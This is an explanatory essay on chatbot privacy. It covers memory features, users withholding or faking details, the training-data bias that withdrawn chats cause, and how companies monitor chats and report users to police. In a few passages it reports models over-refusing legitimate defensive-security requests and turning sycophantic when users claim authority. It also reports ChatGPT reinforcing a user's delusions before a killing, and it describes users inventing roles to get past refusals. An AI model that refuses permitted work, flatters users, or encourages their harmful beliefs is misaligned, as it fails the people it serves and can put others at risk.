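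Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the ChatGPT memories they studied. They found data that the law specially protects, such as data on health or religion, in 7%, and 35% of participants had health information in their memories. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the memories, and human annotators agreed with it only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

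About half of the memories (52%) described what the user thought, wanted or felt, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. Since 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written, ChatGPT mostly kept things people had mentioned in passing and only occasionally went beyond them. When it did, a question about this week's cough could become a note that the user has a persistent cough.

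Zaman and Hoque go further and argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest details, but their figures don't support this. High-risk entries made up 3.6% of both the conversations and the memories. Stigmatised conditions fell from 8% of the health disclosures in conversations to 5% of those in memories, and symptoms from 16% to 4%. The researchers rated more than half of the memories they counted as health disclosures "no risk", their lowest score. Both teams also studied an older version of the feature. OpenAI has since introduced a newer version that builds its notes in the background from many conversations, which gives users even less reason to notice what it keeps.

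A memory about the woman with the sleeping tablets might record that she drinks a bottle of wine most evenings, which she typed once to get a safe answer about her medicines. Her former husband's lawyer, if he ever obtained her account data, could read that note in seconds instead of searching through hundreds of chats.

A language model can still guess personal facts that people leave out. Zaman and Garimella removed names, places and the messages in which their 1,057 donors described themselves, then asked a model to guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. Its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false ones, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the information the model needed to guess country and gender.

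The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It mistook half of the women for men, placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A careful user can therefore be profiled incorrectly even if everything they write is true.

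### What nobody typed

If someone's ChatGPT history never mentions alcohol, the person may not drink, may ask a doctor about it instead, or may be afraid to type it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only with information from outside the log, such as an anonymous questionnaire, or by comparing the same people's chats before and after an event that gave them reason to worry about surveillance.

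Researchers could compare chats before and after an event such as a court order or an arrest based on a suspect's chats. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT conversations and the 2026 *Heppner* ruling both have exact dates and received press coverage. Researchers would choose sensitive topics in advance, along with harmless ones for comparison, and fit the interrupted time series model that Penney used for Wikipedia. Chat logs would also let them follow the same account over time and count the personal details in each sensitive chat, which Penney couldn't do. A drop in the number of sensitive chats would suggest that people were avoiding those topics. If the number stayed the same but the chats contained fewer personal details, that would suggest people were withholding information.

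A search of preprints, though not exhaustive, found no such study. The nearest is *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), which applied the same model to online posts about chatbot security and privacy. It counted daily posts for seven weeks before and after events such as the March 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Discussion of particular worries peaked after some events. These peaks help to identify which events people noticed, but they don't show whether people changed what they told chatbots, since someone can complain about ChatGPT on a forum and still tell it about their divorce.

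Donated chat histories are probably too small to show whether fear of surveillance makes people discuss sensitive subjects less. Zaman and Hoque's donors had about 3,100 conversations on stigmatised matters in the 39 months after ChatGPT's launch, or roughly 80 a month. After the Snowden disclosures, sensitive Google searches fell by 5 to 10%. Views of Wikipedia's terrorism articles fell by 20 to 30%, but that was only about 10 percentage points more than the fall across English Wikipedia. A 10% fall in the donors' conversations would be 8 a month, and a monthly count of 80 varies by about 9 by chance.

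OpenAI has far more data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that consumer accounts handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. It estimates that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million a day. With that many messages, researchers could detect a fall of even 1%, provided they could rule out other causes.

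Companies can also analyse chat logs to answer outside researchers' questions. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, using about 250,000 conversations for each. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and covered the weeks around the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after. The same arrangement would work for comparing conversations before and after an arrest.

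But METR's sample contained only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A study of fear couldn't use a sample like that, because the people who reacted most strongly might have opted out. Frightened chatbot users can also delete last month's chats, whereas Wikipedia readers can't delete their page views. Those deletions would lower the count for the period before the event and hide some of the drop. To prevent this, the company would need to count chats by topic on the day people write them and keep the totals.

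### How withdrawn chats distort the data

Most consumer chatbots train on users' conversations unless the user objects. People can keep a conversation out of the training data by opting out, deleting it, or not having it at all. Opting out usually covers only later chats, so someone who regrets what they said in an older one has to delete it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* limits the opt-out to new conversations, and Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) applies the user's choice to new or resumed ones.

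An opt-out removes a person's chats about recipes and spreadsheets along with their secrets, so it distorts the data only if people who opt out talk about different things from people who don't. Deletion and self-censorship can remove the secrets and leave the rest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people write 1,000 chats, 100 of them sensitive, and withdraw half of the sensitive chats and a tenth of the others.

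| Kind of chat | Written | Withdrawn | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Other | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

The sensitive share falls from 10% to 50 ÷ 860, or 5.8%. In general,

share left = s(1 − w) ÷ (s(1 − w) + (1 − s)(1 − v))

where s is the original sensitive share, w is the fraction of sensitive chats that people withdraw, and v is the fraction of other chats. If w and v are equal, the share doesn't change, however much people withdraw. A company could lose 90% of its chats evenly and still have 10% sensitive ones. In the example it loses only 14% of its chats, which it might hardly notice, but half of those on sensitive subjects.

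Withdrawn chats can also affect research. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had opted out of training, along with deleted chats, closed or banned accounts, minors, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They call their sample representative and conclude that people use ChatGPT fairly little for companionship and emotional matters. If people had withdrawn chats at the rates in the example, the true share of messages about relationships and personal reflection would have been about 3.4%, rather than the 1.9% they found. The study would have missed almost half of these messages, but its conclusion that the share is small would still hold.

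### Why reweighting often fails

Statisticians can correct a lopsided sample by giving some cases more weight than others. In the example, they would count each remaining sensitive chat twice (100 ÷ 50) and each other chat 1.11 times (900 ÷ 810), which restores the 10%. For this to work, they must know how many sensitive chats people originally wrote and be able to recognise the ones that remain. The remaining chats must also resemble the missing ones.

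Suppose that 80 of the 100 sensitive chats were about illness and 20 were about something a lawyer could use against the user, and that people withdrew 30 of the illness chats and all 20 of the others.

| Kind of chat | Written | Left for training | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 80 | 50 | 100 |
| Could be used in court | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 900 | 810 | 900 |

The sensitive share is back to the correct 10%, but all of it is now about illness. The adjusted data has more chats about illness than people wrote, and still none of the chats that could end up in court, because there were none left to double. Even if two of those 20 had survived, the company would have to count each of them ten times, and the two people who weren't afraid to leave such a chat in their account may not represent the 18 who were.

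Withholding information causes problems even when the chat stays in the data. If the woman asks about her two medicines but leaves out the wine, the company sees only an ordinary medical question. Counting that chat twice adds another person who apparently doesn't drink. The company may also misjudge who wrote a chat. If it tried to balance men and women using guesses like those in Zaman and Garimella's test, it would count half the women as men.

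Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots, which people press mostly when something has gone wrong. It cites one deployed system whose quality appeared to be 34% based on feedback but was actually 83%. Some types of conversation were more than 28 times as likely to receive feedback as others. The remedy is to estimate quality separately for each type of conversation and average the results, weighted by how common each type is.

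The company still has the conversations that nobody rated, so it can count them. It can also count the chats of users who opt out of training, since it scans those for safety anyway. It could count deleted chats only if it had saved totals before the deletion, and it can't count chats that people never started. The feedback buttons also distort the training data. With some providers, pressing one overrides the opt-out, so the data would include those users' chats mainly when an answer had annoyed them.

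A company might instead fill the gaps with invented conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compares real mental health conversations with ones in which a language model played the patient. Both contained almost the same amount of personal information, with 9.11 details per real conversation and 9.03 per invented one. But the invented patients disclosed their level of depression, distress and diagnoses two to three times as often as real people, and their sex, age, education or pregnancy less often. Real patients tend to reveal symptoms gradually and selectively. Training data made from the invented conversations would include too many people who announce their condition at once, and too few of the hesitant ones whose chats were missing.

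### False details are worse than gaps

Suppose 100 people ask about the sleeping tablet. Seventy hardly drink and say so. Of the 30 who drink heavily, 10 admit it and 20 don't mention alcohol. A researcher can see the 20 blanks and conclude that between 10 and 30 of the 100 drink heavily, a wide range that includes the true figure.

Now suppose that the 20 instead write that they have a glass of wine at weekends. No answers are blank, and the data show 10 heavy drinkers and 90 light ones, with no sign of a mistake. Reweighting gives the false answers as much weight as the true ones, and more chats of the same kind would only make the wrong figure look more certain. If some of the 20 later tell the chatbot that they could hardly wake up, a model trained on their chats may learn to associate trouble waking up with one glass of wine.

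Some lies do less damage than this. A user who pretends to be asking for a sister usually still gives accurate medical facts, and invented names are almost harmless. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one participant who had used a privacy panel described "removing or faking such data wherever possible". Faking an address rarely affects the answer, but faking an age might, since doctors often prescribe lower doses to older people. For a company that trains AI on these chats, a panel that deletes such details is safer than one that replaces them.

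### Who chooses to share

The best measurements of how privacy choices distort data come from social media. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), Lin and Strulov-Shlain gave 5,028 Facebook users a list of prices and asked at which ones they would sell parts of their data, such as their posts, likes and list of friends. The rules made it in participants' financial interest to answer honestly. The researchers randomly varied the prices on the list and whether sharing was the preselected choice.

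In the published version, people asked for 22% less money to share their data when sharing was preselected than when they had to select it themselves. They asked for 37% less when the list of prices ran from $0 to $50 than when it ran from $50 to $100. The people who asked for the least tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and these groups were also more easily swayed by the presentation. A firm that designs its form to collect as much data as possible can therefore make these groups even more overrepresented in its data. The 2023 draft estimates that, for a given price, switching from the design that collects the most data to the one that distorts it least would reduce the distortion by 46.5% on average and the amount of data by only 7.7%.

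Some people also reacted against the low prices. The share who refused to sell at any price, or named an extremely high one, rose from 15.5% to 21.2% when the list stopped at $50. So a company that pushes prices too low may lose the most reluctant people.

These results concern Facebook data that people sell, and they describe who shares but not what the missing data would have contained. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, an earlier experiment by Lin, tested two ways for firms to correct the distortion. Both worked well when firms used the data to draw conclusions about consumers. Training a chatbot is harder because the company needs the text of the missing conversations as well as a correct average.

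Chatbot companies have published almost nothing that would allow a similar estimate. A search found no opt-out rate for OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic must know its own, because it required existing users to choose whether to opt out by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. The only company figure available comes from Cursor, a programming assistant. According to the software developer Willison (2025), Cursor says that half of its users have privacy mode on. But according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, the mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. Many of these users may therefore never have made a choice, and employers have commercial reasons to protect their code. In the British survey of regular chatbot users, only 7% said they had turned off training.

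The gap between 7% and 50% may have more to do with how the choices were presented than with fear. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied the cookie banners people saw. With a neutral design, people accepted all cookies more than half the time, but putting some options behind extra clicks changed their choices considerably. Many closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

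Even an exact opt-out rate would not be enough to calculate the distortion. If people in the example had withdrawn 14% of every kind of chat, the company would have lost the same 140 chats, but the share of sensitive chats would still be 10%. To measure the distortion, companies would have to publish how often people withdraw chats on each subject.

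## How missing or false information affects the answers

Users who leave something out because they fear surveillance get worse answers. Facts about the user help an AI system work out which question to answer. For example, whether someone can safely take a sleeping tablet depends on the tablet, their other medicines and their health. Such facts can also reveal a danger the user didn't ask about, and they let the system suggest something the user can do.

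### One question asked four ways

Here are four messages that the woman with the sleeping tablets could send, and what a good answer could do with each.

| What she types | What the answer can contain | What it can't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Both medicines, and a bottle of wine most evenings | A warning that alcohol and sleeping tablets together can slow her breathing; the possibility that the wine is spoiling her sleep; advice to see a doctor before she stops drinking suddenly, because withdrawal can be dangerous | Anything that needs an examination, such as the state of her liver |
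| Both medicines, nothing about wine | A check on whether the two medicines interact; the standard warning about alcohol | Any sign that alcohol is her main risk, or that it may explain the insomnia |
| Both medicines, and "a glass at weekends" | The same check; advice to skip the tablet on nights when she drinks | Advice for a heavy drinker |
| "A friend can't sleep. Are sleeping tablets safe?" | A general list of risks, probably including alcohol and antidepressants | A check on either medicine, or any idea which risk on the list applies |

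The second answer may still protect her, because she knows how much she drinks and can apply the standard warning herself, though she could easily skip it at the end of a reassuring reply. The third is more dangerous because the system has a figure for her drinking and no reason to raise the subject again. It may tell her that a glass at weekends is nothing to worry about.

The trouble with the fourth message is that it's vague, not that it mentions a friend.

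### People leave things out when they have nothing to hide

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use chatbots for medical advice. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented cases to imagine as their own, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. Participants then named the conditions they suspected and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

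Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care and worse at naming conditions.

Missing information explains only part of this gap. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. So roughly 26 of the 60 lost percentage points came from conversations where the model never named a relevant condition, and the other 34 from people failing to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The 26 points also include problems other than missing information, such as narrow questions ("Could this be related to stress?") and messages that the model misread. In one case, two people described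 the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the person added symptoms later. Only one person seems to have withheld something on purpose, to test the model's suggestions. The patients were fictional, so participants had no secrets to protect, and they all had the whole case in front of them. But the cases included irrelevant details, and participants had to decide which mattered.

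People may also make less effort for a machine. According to the science news service idw, Moritz Reis and colleagues at the University of Würzburg ran an experiment in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms. Participants believed that either a chatbot or a doctor would read their reports. Medical Dialogues' *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* gives the average length as 255 characters for the doctor and 228 for the chatbot, about a tenth shorter. These symptoms were invented too, so fear of exposure is an unlikely reason for the difference.

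A complete message can also get a worse answer because of how the patient writes. For *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a doctor's style and in two styles closer to a patient's, and checked that every original fact survived. Twelve fairly small open models made 26% more errors on the patient-style versions. One imagined patient, who had no hallucinations, said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most of the models chose a form of dementia known for hallucinations. The patient-style versions were more than twice as long and often contained extra details, so style may not be the only cause.

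Stronger models lose less accuracy. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 medical cases. Rewriting each case as a patient's message, with all the facts kept, lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, accuracy was 84.4%, so part of the loss came from how the researchers scored longer answers.

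Bean's team tested models from 2024. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* argues that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Models can't supply a symptom that the user never mentioned, but they can get better at asking about it.

### What facts about the user are worth

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much answers improve when the model knows about the person asking. Its benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, such as health, money and relationships. Each combines a question, for example whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the person, such as age, income, mood and any history of self-harm. Six models answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it handled risk, showed empathy and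 fitted the person.

The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them. GPT-4o always had the full profile when it scored, and its scores were close to those of human raters on a sample of 350. But part of the gain comes from the test's design, because an answer written without any facts about the user can hardly score well for fitting that user. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to write half of the questions so that they sounded ordinary but were risky for the person asking, so the gain would probably be smaller for everyday questions.

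When Wu and colleagues gave the models one fact at a time, facts about the person's emotional state and mental health improved the scores most. The empathy score favours such facts, but soldiers and adolescents also hid facts of this kind when an answer could have consequences. Fear may therefore remove the details that would help most.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found a similar gap with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models questions about health and money, and another model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. When the rater knew nothing about the user, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). When it knew that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance through debt, illness and isolation combined, the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Including five facts about the user in the question raised the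 score to almost 4. Even a fairly open user would still get advice that fits somebody else better. The researchers hadn't checked the ratings against experts' ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

Models don't seem to make up for missing facts by guessing. A model may miss that a user is drinking too much even if it can guess her country from years of chats. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested eight leading models that can interpret pictures and text, and reports that none reliably inferred a hidden vulnerability from the picture and the conversation. They gave stock advice instead, such as consulting a professional.

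### How much of the loss comes from fear

No study has measured what share of incomplete messages comes from fear. The design of Bean's trial ruled out fear as a cause, yet 16 of 30 first messages were incomplete. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, but it is clearly high enough that fear needn't explain most incomplete messages.

For a rough idea, suppose 53 in 100 messages would be incomplete without any fear, and fear makes another 5 incomplete. Fear would then account for 5 of 58 incomplete messages, or about 9%. The 5 is invented, but the Swiss surveillance stories had a smaller effect on searching than that.

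That 9% shouldn't be applied to every subject. The woman in the custody dispute is afraid to mention the wine because she knows it matters. When people know that a fact is important and could be used against them, fear may well be their main reason for leaving it out, as it seems to have been for many of the soldiers who hid suicidal thoughts.

A study by Kempermann and colleagues suggests that people have some idea of what matters. The researchers showed regular chatbot users a list of 14 facts, such as income and health, and asked which they would be most likely to include in a question. For health questions, the users' top five shared an average of 4.5 facts with the top five that professionals chose, compared with about 1.8 for two random choices. But the users chose from a list, whereas someone facing an empty text box has to think of the facts alone. The researchers also averaged the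 rankings of 100 people for each topic, and the users reported what they would disclose, which may be more than they do.

### Asking for what is missing

If people mostly forget or don't realise what matters, the system could help by asking. Wu and colleagues built an agent that can put off answering until it knows enough about the user. This raised the average safety score from 2.86 to 3.56, and planning which facts to ask for raised it to 3.77. The agent needed only 2.7 questions on average. However, its answers came from a stored profile, so the tests didn't include users who refuse to answer or lie.

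Several projects in 2026 have worked on which questions AI systems should ask. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces a training method and AskBench, a benchmark for clarifying questions. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) removes details such as diabetes or an allergy from health questions, so the system has to ask about them. Reis and colleagues also want developers to program chatbots to request missing details, as Bartsch reports for the University of Würzburg.

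*Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a more precise method for medical risk scores. A language model reads a doctor's notes and marks each fact as present, explicitly absent or unknown. Ordinary code then works out the highest and lowest scores still possible. If these lead to different decisions, the system asks only about facts that could change the decision. In the sleeping tablet example, a system like this would treat her drinking as unknown if she hadn't mentioned it, and would ask about it because the answer could change the advice. A system that could record only "yes" or "no" might treat her as someone who doesn't drink.

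A chatbot's questions help users who forgot to mention something more than users who are afraid to mention it. If the chatbot asks a frightened user how much she drinks, she has to admit to the wine, refuse to answer or lie, as the soldiers did on their forms. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots that pressed people for personal details also got more false ones.

A conditional answer avoids this problem. In the four emergency cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined, 60% of the models' free-text answers advised more urgent care depending on something the patient should check or report. A chatbot could tell the woman that anyone who drinks more than a glass or two in the evening shouldn't take the tablet, and that heavy drinkers should see a doctor before stopping. She would learn what she needs without saying how much she drinks. But she would have to recognise that the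 description applied to her, and an answer that covered everything a patient might hide would be too long to read.

### False claims and trust

People can also lie to get an answer that a chatbot might otherwise refuse. Someone asking about a dangerous dose might claim to be a nurse. Models can be too ready to accept such claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites studies in which a role that suggested authority made models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored facts about a user can make a harmful request look legitimate. A false profession saved in the chatbot's memory could therefore influence its answers months later.

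Such a lie could harm the woman even if it worked. If she posed as a nurse asking about a patient, the chatbot might give her doses and drug names but leave out the advice it would give someone taking the tablets herself.

Models can also refuse too often. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to chatbots while defending computer networks against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing words like "exploit", the models refused 50.0% of those that mentioned permission and 28.7% of those that didn't.

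Students may have mentioned their permission mainly in riskier requests, which would explain part of the difference. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The published percentages imply about 142 such requests, so refusals fell from about 31 to 19. The researchers suggest that models learned to associate these statements with attackers, who often make them falsely, or that models treat a justification as a sign that a request is sensitive. They didn't examine the training, so neither explanation is certain. The models they tested date from 2024.

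The first explanation is plausible because false claims make true ones less credible. Suppose 100 people ask about a dangerous dose, and 10 of them are nurses who say so. If 5 of the other 90 also claim to be nurses, two-thirds of the claims are true, but if 30 do, only a quarter are. A system that can't check the claim should trust it much less in the second case, so honest nurses would get worse answers.

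If someone who is merely curious about poisons pretends to be writing a novel because they are afraid of how the question looks, the next real novelist who asks will be a little harder to believe. Most lies that people tell out of fear, such as a false name or an invented sister, wouldn't cause this problem because they aren't used to justify a suspicious question.

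## What fear of reporting does to safety monitoring

AI companies monitor chats for signs that a user may hurt someone, and occasionally they report a user to the police. News of these reports reaches millions of other users, who may become more careful about what they type. That could make the monitoring less useful, because a company can detect a threat only if somebody types it. It could also leave people in distress without help.

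### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software first checks what users type and how they behave. The software includes classifiers, blocklists, tools that recognise known illegal files, and models that reason about a conversation.

When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the message and the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behaviour. Software can miss that a violent sentence comes from a thriller or a history essay. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or ask for a closer look. A ban closes the account and any others that OpenAI can link to the same person, though the user can appeal.

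Staff investigate a smaller number of cases further and rate the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI doesn't mention telling users when a reviewer dismisses a flag, so most people probably never learn whether anyone read their chat.

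OpenAI's published procedure for contacting the police covers harm "to others", so an adult who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT for fear of the police is afraid of something the procedure does not include. An adult who writes about suicide gets local helpline numbers, encouragement to talk to a professional or someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account, and OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions giving emergency responders the information they need to protect a teenager. But the company's privacy policy gives it wider discretion, and few users will have read either document.

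### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. The German broadcaster DW reports that she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June because of messages about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Dupré adds in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that several reviewers had urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account instead.

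O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had banned the attacker's account without alerting anyone who could visit her. Staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a report. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the same account. O'Leary also disclosed that, despite the ban, the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

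O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed them before the shooting without reviewing old cases. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

In a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published on 24 April, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Victims' families have brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI.

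Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police would have had eight months to act on it. They might have removed the guns the attacker had access to at home, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file.

### A joke and a diary

On a Friday in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. The user told the San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by 4 September (Brinsa, 2026, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*). Anthropic's spokesperson described the episode as its safeguards "working as intended".

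That is hard to accept because more than three days was a long time to wait if staff took the threat seriously from the start. Perhaps nobody reviewed the flag over the weekend, but a real attacker could have acted during that time.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Anthropic told police a man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts. This kept the rest of his conversations private, but it left officers with the company's summary, which can make a bad joke look the same as a real plan.

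On 26 and 27 September, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and then that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read and reported them, according to the arrest report cited in Constantin (2026), *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police*. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faces a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting. The police didn't have to show that she was preparing an attack, because the threat itself can be a crime in Florida.

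According to the sheriff, the arrested woman later said that she used AI like a "diary". In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) infers that she didn't know employees could read what she typed. If that is right, fear of being reported could not have stopped her from typing it. But it could stop other people who use a chatbot as a diary and have read about her arrest, especially since the sheriff used the case to warn users that they are "never truly anonymous".

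Anthropic has made other reports, although the evidence comes from small outlets. Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counts at least nine police reports this year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of them involved Claude chats, and Anthropic gave police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted the threat. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a man in South Korea who threatened Anthropic's headquarters. The company passed his messages and data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him but found nothing dangerous.

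All of these except the Florida case were threats against Anthropic. Most people would call the police about a threat to their own lives, so the cases are weak evidence of what Anthropic does when a user threatens a neighbour or a former wife.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has published only one total for its police referrals: more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. In the first half of the year, it received about seven government requests a week for the contents of chats or in an emergency. Unless those requests have more than doubled since, OpenAI now makes police referrals more often than it receives such requests.

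Far more people might fear a referral than are referred. ABC7's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is about 80,000 people for each referral. This ratio shows how many users could be frightened by a procedure that is almost never meant for them, but it doesn't measure their risk of being referred, since OpenAI refers people who may harm others.

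OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots. It doesn't say how many led to arrests, how many involved a threat to a particular person, or which countries they concerned. Rijo found that the company supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

The other concerned a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which could matter if the replies encouraged him or showed that he was inventing a story.

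The referral may well have protected the boy. But 54 days before 13 August was 20 June, so the arrest apparently came before the third quarter began. The case shows that a referral can help, but it isn't evidence of what the 200 referrals did.

### The limits of 30 October

When OpenAI published that total on 30 October, it also announced limits that don't involve the police. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online, and will not reconstruct how an attacker got and used weapons. People can still ask how an attack affected the victims and how to recognise warning signs. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Historians and novelists will therefore get less help, but users won't get more detail by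 pretending to be one.

Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when their questions look harmless. OpenAI uses signals such as behaviour to estimate which users are under 18. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through another company, Persona, but those who want to remain anonymous might prefer to drop the question.

ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. This is a much milder penalty than a police visit, but probably far more people will experience it. It also makes the monitoring visible, since a user whose chat suddenly ends will realise that something they typed triggered it. Someone who is obsessed with revenge and wants help letting it go could lose the conversation just when it might help.

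### What a report can prevent

Supporters of reporting point out that a company may be the only one that knows about a threat, because some attackers write about violence before they act, and the people around them may never see what they wrote. Police can find out whether the user owns a gun or has been the subject of earlier complaints, and they can talk to the family. A company can do none of this, and closing the account leaves the person as dangerous as before.

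Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. Canada puts no such duty on AI companies. Giansante argues that companies will tend to do nothing as long as they set their own threshold for reporting and face no consequences for getting it wrong.

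The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may already have changed companies' incentives to report users. A company that expects to pay for a missed attack, but not for a false alarm, has good reason to report doubtful cases. A legal duty to report, with penalties only for failing to do so, would give it even more reason.

Reporting may also prevent harm by keeping dangerous people away from chatbots. Dupré lists several violent cases in which ChatGPT seems to have played a part. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked it whether a shooting there would make the news, and he sought its help with his gun just before the attack. In Connecticut, ChatGPT supported the delusions of a man who thought his mother was trying to poison him, and who killed her and then himself.

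If fear had kept these men from confiding in ChatGPT, they would have had less help and encouragement. Monitoring can therefore do some good even when it detects nobody. The men might still have killed, as people did before chatbots existed.

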